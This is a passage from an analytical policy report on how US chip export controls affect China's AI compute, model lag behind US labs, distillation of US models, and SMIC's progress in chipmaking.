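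A single case can change these totals considerably. When American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro in March 2026, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Another case may lower the totals. Epoch AI's list includes about 111,000 H100e, nearly 40% of everything on it, that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*), and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

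More recent evidence also points to a higher total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The servers in the Supermicro case can be used to convert this roughly to H100e. They held about 141,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count and would have needed over 100 megawatts by Grunewald's estimate. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is up to about two million H100e, three times Epoch AI's median. SemiAnalysis's figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, and the company shares most of the underlying data only with paying clients.

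Outsiders can check trade statistics for signs of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspect trade. Customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones, and the two sources cover different countries, so the figures are better evidence that smuggling rose than of any particular total.

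### Huawei's chips

In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also ran his comparison with 800,000, double the highest public estimate, as a deliberately aggressive case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which is four times the official figure and equal to McGuire's aggressive case.

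Memory probably explains much of the error. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei turned out to have more memory than SemiAnalysis had assumed. According to Epoch AI, it had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory and silicon in 2024 and 2025, and used much of it for its 2025 chips.

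The foreign silicon came largely from TSMC, which made dies for a front company that passed them to Huawei. Early accounts put the number at over two million, and McGuire put it at nearly three million. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so these chips needed about 2.4 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC. Much of what analysts call domestic production has so far relied on foreign dies that got past the controls. Cottier and Bye's sales figures would also raise the domestic row of the table to about 1.1 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range.

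Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. About 510,000 of them depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei's stockpile of that memory runs out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, compared with just under 4% in 2026. The controls on memory and on TSMC's customers may therefore reduce Huawei's output more from 2027 than they have so far.

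Cottier and Bye also show that this stock is thinly spread. They counted the cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to work out how much power its buildings could use, and from that estimated that the site runs 81,000 H100e (range 36,000 to 141,000). It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

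### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain row in the table. ChinaTalk built its estimate from the known overseas projects of Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier for unreported capacity. None of the four big American cloud companies would say what share of its compute serves Chinese customers. In May 2026, King calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already add over 60% to China's compute.

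The US government had no figure either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice, an American agency was still mapping how much computing power Chinese firms rented. Until then, such renting was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the distance. But a developer can run a whole training job inside the foreign data centre, so distance alone is a weak reason to leave these chips out of the estimate.

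The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule targets this route. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, and on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. Nvidia reportedly responded at once by telling its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, Nanos and colleagues write.

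Forecasts made before the rule estimate what would have happened without it. In October, the Institute for Progress expected the compute China rents to grow from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and China's total compute, including rentals, to reach 8.8 million. If the rule stopped all renting, which is unlikely, the 2027 total would be about a third lower.

### Why less is missing than the rules forbid

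China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. If Chinese firms had kept that share of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip designers had produced by early 2026, they would have had 4 to 5 million. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that they had about 2.8 million from stockpiles, downgraded chips, smuggling, renting and Huawei, which leaves 1.2 to 2.2 million missing. Counting the full 4 to 5 million as withheld would therefore make the shortage look two to three times as large as it was. Using the ends of ChinaTalk's range instead, the missing amount runs from nothing to 3.2 million.

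This estimate is crude because it treats a share of revenue as a share of compute, and because American spending on AI has grown so fast since 2022 that Chinese firms might not have kept up even without the controls. Any estimate of the compute withheld is bound to be more uncertain than the estimate of China's actual stock, since it combines the error in that stock with the error in estimating what China would have had without the controls.

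Idle chips complicate the estimate further. If Chinese data centres have spare capacity, their owners can use it to absorb part of a ban, and some of the banned chips would have stood idle too. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* and treat the idea that China's data centres are empty as a lazy assumption, although reports often cite high vacancy rates. They also found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Poor performance has the opposite effect to spare capacity. A million H100e in China probably does less work than a million in the United States, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

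Beijing has also limited purchases itself. When Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chips, citing security, and Nvidia sold none, according to Brookings. The forecasts for the stronger H200 then shrank step by step:

- In December 2025 McGuire worked through the effects of exporting three million H200s in 2026.
- In March 2026 the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to one million, about four times the compute that China could manufacture itself that year.
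- Beijing authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies had not turned the approvals into orders by early 2026, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* records.
- By November 2026 only about 40,000 had entered mainland China, on Grunewald's estimate.

American law did not withhold the chips that Chinese firms could have bought under licence but didn't. Whether to count them depends on what would have happened without the controls. McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly blocked H20s as a bargaining tactic to win access to better chips. If so, it would have had no reason to block them without the controls. Beijing's later plans, however, suggest a more lasting preference for Chinese chips. A draft $295 billion plan for a national grid of AI data centres would have them run on 80% domestic chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan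 to build national AI data center grid*). That preference may be a response to the controls, so the controls may have contributed to this part of the shortage too.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

The December 2026 note from Rhodium Group projects the compute ratio under two American policies. This is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Other definitions give very different numbers. The Institute for Progress estimates the American advantage at about 16 to 1, counting only training compute.

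In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration bargains with China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress act against smuggling and unregulated renting, and they withdraw the H200 licences.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, strong growth |
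|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (the peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

The 2027 figures depend mainly on enforcement, because Chinese factories can't add much compute in a year. If American compute stays the same, a ratio that doubles from 6 to 12 means that Chinese firms lose half their compute. A loss of that size is plausible, since smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute by Grunewald's estimate and just over half of the total in the table above. But enforcement would have to close both routes almost completely within a year, and no earlier round of controls came close to that.

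The growth of Chinese chip production affects the 2030 ratio most in the enforcement scenario, where faster growth lowers it from 17 to 5. The effect is smaller in the transactional scenario, where American chips make up more of the Chinese stock. Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 5 to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 to 5 if it grows quickly. A ratio of 5 in 2030 could therefore result from strict enforcement and fast growth in Chinese production, or from a lenient policy and slow growth.

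Epoch AI's work on Huawei supports the weak case. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, the company would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The fourfold underestimate of Huawei's production in 2025 counts against this view, but foreign stockpiles explain much of that error, and they can't boost production again once Huawei has used them up.

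Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either. It gives no ratio for that path.

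## Turning a shortage of chips into months of delay

Rhodium Group's scenarios give compute ratios, which an analyst still has to convert into months of delay. The conversion depends on how fast the leader's compute is growing. If the leader quadruples its training compute every year, a rival with a quarter of that compute is one year behind.

### The simplest conversion

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on the compute used to train it. The leader multiplies its training compute by g every year, and the rival always has 1/R as much. The rival's newest model then matches one that the leader trained L years ago, when the leader's compute was R times smaller than it is now. So g^L = R, which gives a lag in months of

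L = 12 · ln(R) / ln(g)

McGuire puts g at 4.2 since 2018. With a compute ratio of 10, the lag is about 19 months.

Now suppose an export control raises the ratio from R₀ to R₁ and leaves the leader's growth unchanged. The delay is the difference between the two lags:

D = 12 · ln(R₁/R₀) / ln(g)

The added delay depends only on the proportional change in the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds about six months, whether it goes from 3 to 6 or from 50 to 100. Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, which would double the 2027 ratio, would therefore add about six months to Chinese developers' delay.

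Commentators use the same conversion informally. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies a g between 3.2 and 10. It also relays the Institute for Progress's projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of much better chips. By the formula, smuggling alone would shorten China's delay by nine to ten months. That overstates the effect, because developers also train on chips from earlier years, which the projections leave out.

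The growth rate is the more certain input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates it at 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across that interval, a ratio of 10 means a lag of 15 to 20 months.

Estimates of the ratio vary far more. A simple count of chips, such as CSIS's for the end of 2025, gives a ratio of about three. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times the compute of Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Ratios of 3, 10 and 100 convert to lags of 9, 19 and 39 months.

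The formula strictly requires the ratio between the two sides' largest training runs, which can be much smaller than the national ratio. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single run.

The assumption that compute determines capability has some support. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of success by about 2.2, and compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Among all 809 models, however, it explained only 32% of the differences in score. Two models from the same company could differ in efficiency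 by a factor of more than 40.

### The observed lag is much shorter

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for early 2026. At g = 4.2, that corresponds to an effective ratio of only 2.6. DeepSeek's R1 is a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. The formula predicts a lag of 19 months, but R1 came out one to four months after o1.

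Progress that both sides share explains part of the difference. Mertens and colleagues found that general improvements in methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4 a year. If Chinese developers get these improvements at the same time as American ones, the compute ratio stays the same, but *effective* compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows about fourteenfold a year instead of fourfold. At that rate, a tenfold ratio amounts to a delay of ten to eleven months, and the observed eight months would correspond to an effective ratio of nearly 6. The fourteenfold figure is only a rough guide to the frontier because the 7.5 is an average over many models on one test.

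The remaining difference requires something that helps the rival more than the leader, because a method that makes both equally more efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways this could happen for laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's compute: inventing better methods faster, copying the frontier's ideas, and training on the outputs of frontier models.

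Faster invention is the least likely of the three. A shortage does push companies to take risks on designs that need less compute. DeepSeek's V3 model needed 2.8 million GPU-hours for its final training run, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI found that V3's most effective innovations work best at large scale, so a company with more compute gains more from adopting them. American laboratories also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

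Researchers disagree about how much compute algorithmic innovation takes. Epoch AI points out that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware to keep up the current pace, so export controls are unlikely to slow it. Both can be right, because a catalogue of successful innovations leaves out the failed experiments that a laboratory also had to run.

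The evidence on how quickly rivals copy ideas is clearer. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with few public details to work from. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1. These are examples of *spillovers*, in which a rival gains knowledge without doing all the work of discovering it.

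Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap. American laboratories benefit from spillovers too, since they read Chinese papers and hire their rivals' researchers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything.

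### Training on a stronger model's answers

Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. In the everyday sense, distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The weaker model's developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training at a small fraction of the cost.

The clearest results come from DeepSeek, which trained several small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's output. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a science test. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word it produces.

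| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it lost more than half on the other two tests. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the original training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. An analyst who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation could easily close a tenfold gap.

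Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens (the word fragments that models read). Its developers also used improvements other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, and they do slightly worse on many tests. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

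Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" but does not close it. The observed lag fits that guess, since reducing a ratio of 10 to an effective 2.6 requires a factor of 3.8. This is weak evidence, though, because the true ratio might be 6 or 20, and shared progress could account for part of the factor.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

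American companies and officials think distillation matters a great deal. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported Chinese distillation of their models. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, attributing over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to Alibaba, which brings the total to at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP. In September 2026, three American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

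These figures, most of which come from Anthropic alone, measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and did not consider distillation a crucial factor for any of the three.

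The sceptics base their case on how developers train reasoning models. Developers first show the model worked examples, which can come from a stronger model. Then they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks its answers, and training reinforces what worked. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the large gains come from this second stage, where the model must learn from its own attempts. Worked examples make early training easier, but DeepSeek showed that it could train a reasoning model without them, if less efficiently. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a new field, and that its effect is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning.

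Both men may have a stake in their conclusion because they work, or have worked, on models trained on other models' output, while the American laboratories have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. The dates provide a check that doesn't depend on either side. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left very little time for Fable 5 to influence it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect.

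The longer record is less clear. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the Chinese models were 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, so the gap widened while they were under way. That counts against distillation as the main explanation. But the campaigns may have started earlier and helped the Chinese models catch up before 2025, and scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since autumn 2025. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores cannot separate distillation from China's own engineering gains.

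The important question for policy is how much Chinese developers would slow down if they lost access. Beren expects little effect, because China has plenty of experts who could write the training examples instead. The newsletter Interconnected expects a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories without large businesses of their own. The White House's view is closer to theirs than its accusations suggest. In a memorandum reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser accepted that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question by training the same large model with and without a rival's output.

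### Whether catching up shortens the delay

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a shorter delay. Let k be the *catch-up factor*, the number by which copying and distillation divide the compute ratio R. The lag becomes 12 · ln(R/k)/ln(g). If k is the same with and without the control, it cancels when the two lags are subtracted, and doubling the ratio still adds about six months. Distillation could have cut China's lag from 19 months to eight without changing the delay from the chip controls.

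The catch-up factor changes the delay only if the control changes the factor. Write k₁ for its value under the control and k₀ for its value without:

D = 12 · [ln(R₁/R₀) − ln(k₁/k₀)] / ln(g)

If the shortage of chips drives Chinese laboratories to distil twice as effectively, that gain cancels a doubling of the compute ratio. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) supports this possibility, since it treats distillation as one of China's ways around the controls. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone short of it. But Beren says laboratories distil because asking a model is far cheaper than paying human experts. That would be true even without controls, so k₀ may be close to k₁.

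A different model of catching up gives a much smaller delay. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month by learning from the leader, in addition to its own research. To see the consequence, measure the gap in months of the leader's progress. The leader adds one month of progress each month. The follower's own research adds s months, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of the lag. The lag stops changing when

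L = (1 − s) / δ

In Gan's calibration, s is about 0.13 and δ is about 0.106, which gives a steady lag of 8.2 months. Halving the follower's own research raises the lag only to 8.8 months, and ending that research raises it to 9.4. On this view, chip controls can barely lengthen the lag as long as knowledge keeps flowing to the follower.

That result depends on parameters that nobody has measured. Gan chose them to match two judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. The chosen parameters imply that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, but in a simpler version of the model the share is 58% if the assumed lead is eight months and 94% if it is four. The model was also built for a future period in which AI speeds up its own development.

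The steady-lag calculation also assumes that learning from the leader takes no compute, but the experiments MiniMax and Z.ai pay for suggest otherwise. If a shortage of chips reduced δ by a fifth, the lag would rise from 8.2 to 10.2 months. Blocking knowledge and blocking chips may therefore each reduce δ, and Anthropic wants Washington to do both.

### When the same ratio costs more months

If the leader's compute growth slowed, the same compute ratio would mean a longer lag. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at a rate of 2.5 since 2024. If g fell from 4.2 to that rate, a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 30 months instead of 19, and each doubling of the ratio would add nine months. Such a fall is plausible. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories' compute has grown faster than the total supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it, which cannot continue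 indefinitely. Longer training runs have also provided about a third of compute growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

AI that does AI research could have a similar effect. A laboratory with more chips can run more copies of a better model to write code and test ideas, so its compute advantage also gives it a research advantage. As an invented example, suppose AI triples the leader's research output and doubles the rival's. If research output counts as much as chips do, a compute ratio of 10 then has the effect of a ratio of 15, and the lag grows by more than three months even though neither side's chip supply has changed.

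A lag of the same length could also come to matter more. In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the first half of that distance takes about 15 of those months. A rival six months behind would still be less than halfway when the leader finished.

The evidence that this has begun is limited. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on its coding tool, Codex, was doubling every month. He took that as a sign that they found the tool valuable, but he didn't think the companies' published figures were strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. Rivals can also rent or download strong AI models for their own research, which would keep the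 two sides' research speeds closer together.

### A worked range

The compute estimates for early 2026 give a rough figure for the delay from the chip controls. China had about 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so everyone else had about six times as much (R₁ = 6). Without the controls, if China had kept its old share of Nvidia's sales, the ratio would have been between 3 and 4 (R₀ = 3.5). With g = 4.2 and an unchanged catch-up factor, the estimated delay to Chinese models is 4.5 months. The table changes one input at a time.

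| Input | Starting value | Range | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio without the controls, R₀ | 3.5 | 2 to 7 | 9.2 to −1.3 |
| Ratio with the controls, R₁ | 6 | 3.2 to 10 | −0.7 to 8.8 |
| Change in the catch-up factor, k₁/k₀ | 1 | 1 to 2.3 | 4.5 to −2.5 |
| Yearly growth in compute, g | 4.2 | 2.5 to 14 | 7.1 to 2.4 |

The lowest R₀ is the Institute for Progress's ratio for a year of generous chip sales. The highest is the ratio of American to Chinese cloud companies' investment in AI data centres, which McGuire puts at seven. He attributes most of that gap to the controls, but an analyst who thinks Chinese firms would have spent less anyway could use seven as R₀. The range for R₁ comes from ChinaTalk's uncertainty about the Chinese stock of chips. A k₁/k₀ of 2.3 is the extreme case in which Chinese developers would have copied nothing without the controls. The highest g includes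 shared improvements in methods.

Negative values in the first two rows mean that, with those inputs, the controls withheld no compute, so the delay is zero. A negative value in the third row would be a real gain for Chinese laboratories, because the shortage would have led them to copy so much more that they progressed further than they would have without it.

Combining the inputs that lengthen the delay (R₀ = 2, R₁ = 10 and g = 2.5) gives 21 months. That is hard to believe given the observed lag of eight months, because China would have had to be 13 months ahead of the United States without the controls. Any delay above eight months implies that China would have taken the lead, provided the controls didn't also change the American timeline. Copying can't put a follower ahead, so a delay that long needs evidence that Chinese laboratories would have out-invented American ones. If they would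 have stayed followers, and a follower needs about three months for a training run, the delay is at most about five months. These limits depend on the measured lag, and the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro only about two months behind. On those tests, the delay would be at most two months.

The estimate is most sensitive to R₀, the ratio without the controls. Changing R₀ moves it by more than ten months, compared with nine or ten for R₁, seven for the catch-up factor and less than five for g. Even the narrow disagreement over whether China would have had a fifth or a quarter of the world's compute moves the estimated delay from 3.4 to 5.8 months. Better satellite images and customs records could reduce the uncertainty about R₁, but not about R₀.

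## Predicted and actual delay in Chinese chipmaking

Chipmaking provides a better test of delay estimates than compute ratios do, because analysts made dated predictions about it and engineers can cut open and measure the chips that Chinese companies sell.

### What analysts predicted

Two weeks after the October 2022 rules, analysts told EE Times that the measures would set China's chipmakers back "by generations" (Patterson, 2022, *U.S. Chip Sanctions "Put Temporary Checkmate on China"*). The next year, Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that four leading Chinese companies had "all been set back years": the chipmaker SMIC, the flash memory maker YMTC, the lithography machine maker SMEE, and the AI chip designer Biren. In December 2024, ASML's chief executive said that the ban on EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

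To score the first of these claims, an analyst has to know how long a generation lasts. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and 2 nm chips in late 2025, with 5 nm and 3 nm in between, so each generation took a little over two years. A setback "by generations" means at least two, or at least four or five years. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, estimates that the Chinese industry was previously one to two generations behind the leaders, which is roughly two to five years. Because the industry already lagged by that much, a lag of the same size is not evidence of delay.

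### SMIC's chips

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. Brookings treats the phone as a sign that Huawei had recovered from the American ban. The phone is weak evidence about the effect of the October 2022 export rules, because SMIC had begun shipping an earlier 7 nm chip by mid-2022. It is better evidence about the 2019 refusal to export EUV machines to China and the blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC, which did not stop SMIC from reaching 7 nm.

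The most detailed evidence on SMIC's later progress comes from Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). They sliced up a Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's late-2025 phones, and measured it under an electron microscope. SMIC makes the chip with N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process, which fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N6, a comparable process that can use EUV machines, fits 107.7 million. TSMC began producing N6 in 2020, so SMIC reached that density about five years later. N+3 is still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*.

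SMIC gets this far by multi-patterning, and a formula shows how much further it could go. The finest half-pitch that one exposure can print, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

h = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the manufacturing process but cannot fall below 0.25. *Immersion* DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, have a λ of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so one exposure can print lines no closer than about 71 nm apart. Quadruple patterning turns each printed line into four, with a quarter of the spacing. The tightest layer in N+3 has lines 32.5 nm apart, so the original exposure needs a k₁ of only 0.45. SemiAnalysis calculates that the 28 nm spacing in TSMC's 5 nm process would need 0.39, which is still above the minimum. SMIC could therefore print 5 nm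 chips on the machines it already has, but at a higher cost. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm.

These dates give a rough delay at each node. SMIC reached 7 nm four years after TSMC, but it would have trailed by two to five years anyway, so the delay is between zero and two years. No SMIC chip has yet matched TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020, so the lag there already exceeds six years, and the delay is at least one to four years. That fits the growing delay that American officials wanted. But the EUV refusal came three years before the October 2022 rules and probably accounts for much of the delay, so the analysts of October 2022 can't count all of it as a success for their forecast.

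### Yield, volume and cost

A chipmaker can be measured by its *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work, as well as by the date of its first working chip. Yield determines whether it can sell its chips at a profit. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates conflict. In 2023 SemiAnalysis credited SMIC with good yields on the Mate 60's processor. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* warns that estimates from teardowns, some of which put SMIC only three years behind TSMC, can mislead. A later American Affairs article describes low and inconsistent yields when SMIC pushes its ASML machines to their limits to make Huawei's most advanced designs. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process, probably meaning N+3, at about 20%, without a clear source. At that yield, SMIC has to manufacture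 five chips to get one that works, and the price of that one has to cover the cost of all five.

Production volume differs by product. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). AI chips are scarcer, and Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and passed $3 billion in quarterly revenue for the first time, as James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, attributes such results largely to Chinese customers buying older kinds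 of chip, so an analyst who used SMIC's revenue as the indicator would miss the setback in advanced chips.

Cost and performance look worse for SMIC. Its tightest layer needs quadruple patterning, while TSMC's N6 needs double, and every extra step adds expense and a chance of error. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 performs like Android flagships of three years earlier, whereas SemiAnalysis had judged the Mate 60's chip close to the best of 2021, about two years behind. The gap in energy efficiency is wider. Apple's low-power core ran 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core on integer tests and drew 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's designs are also a few generations old, which explains some of that difference, so the comparison overstates the weakness of SMIC's process.

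Huawei's delay is easier to measure than SMIC's because Huawei already had the chips it later lost access to. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made both, according to CSIS. Huawei was also among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, until the United States cut it off in 2020. The counterfactual date for its 5 nm chips is therefore 2020. Huawei still can't get chips that dense, so its delay is more than six years and growing.

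### Lithography machines

SMEE's record is harder to evaluate because it was already disappointing before the controls. Fuller noted in 2023 that the press had promised breakthroughs at SMEE for years, but none had reached a mass-production factory. The 28 nm immersion machine that SMEE announced that year never reached one either. SMEE's most advanced product on sale still prints at the 90 nm level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

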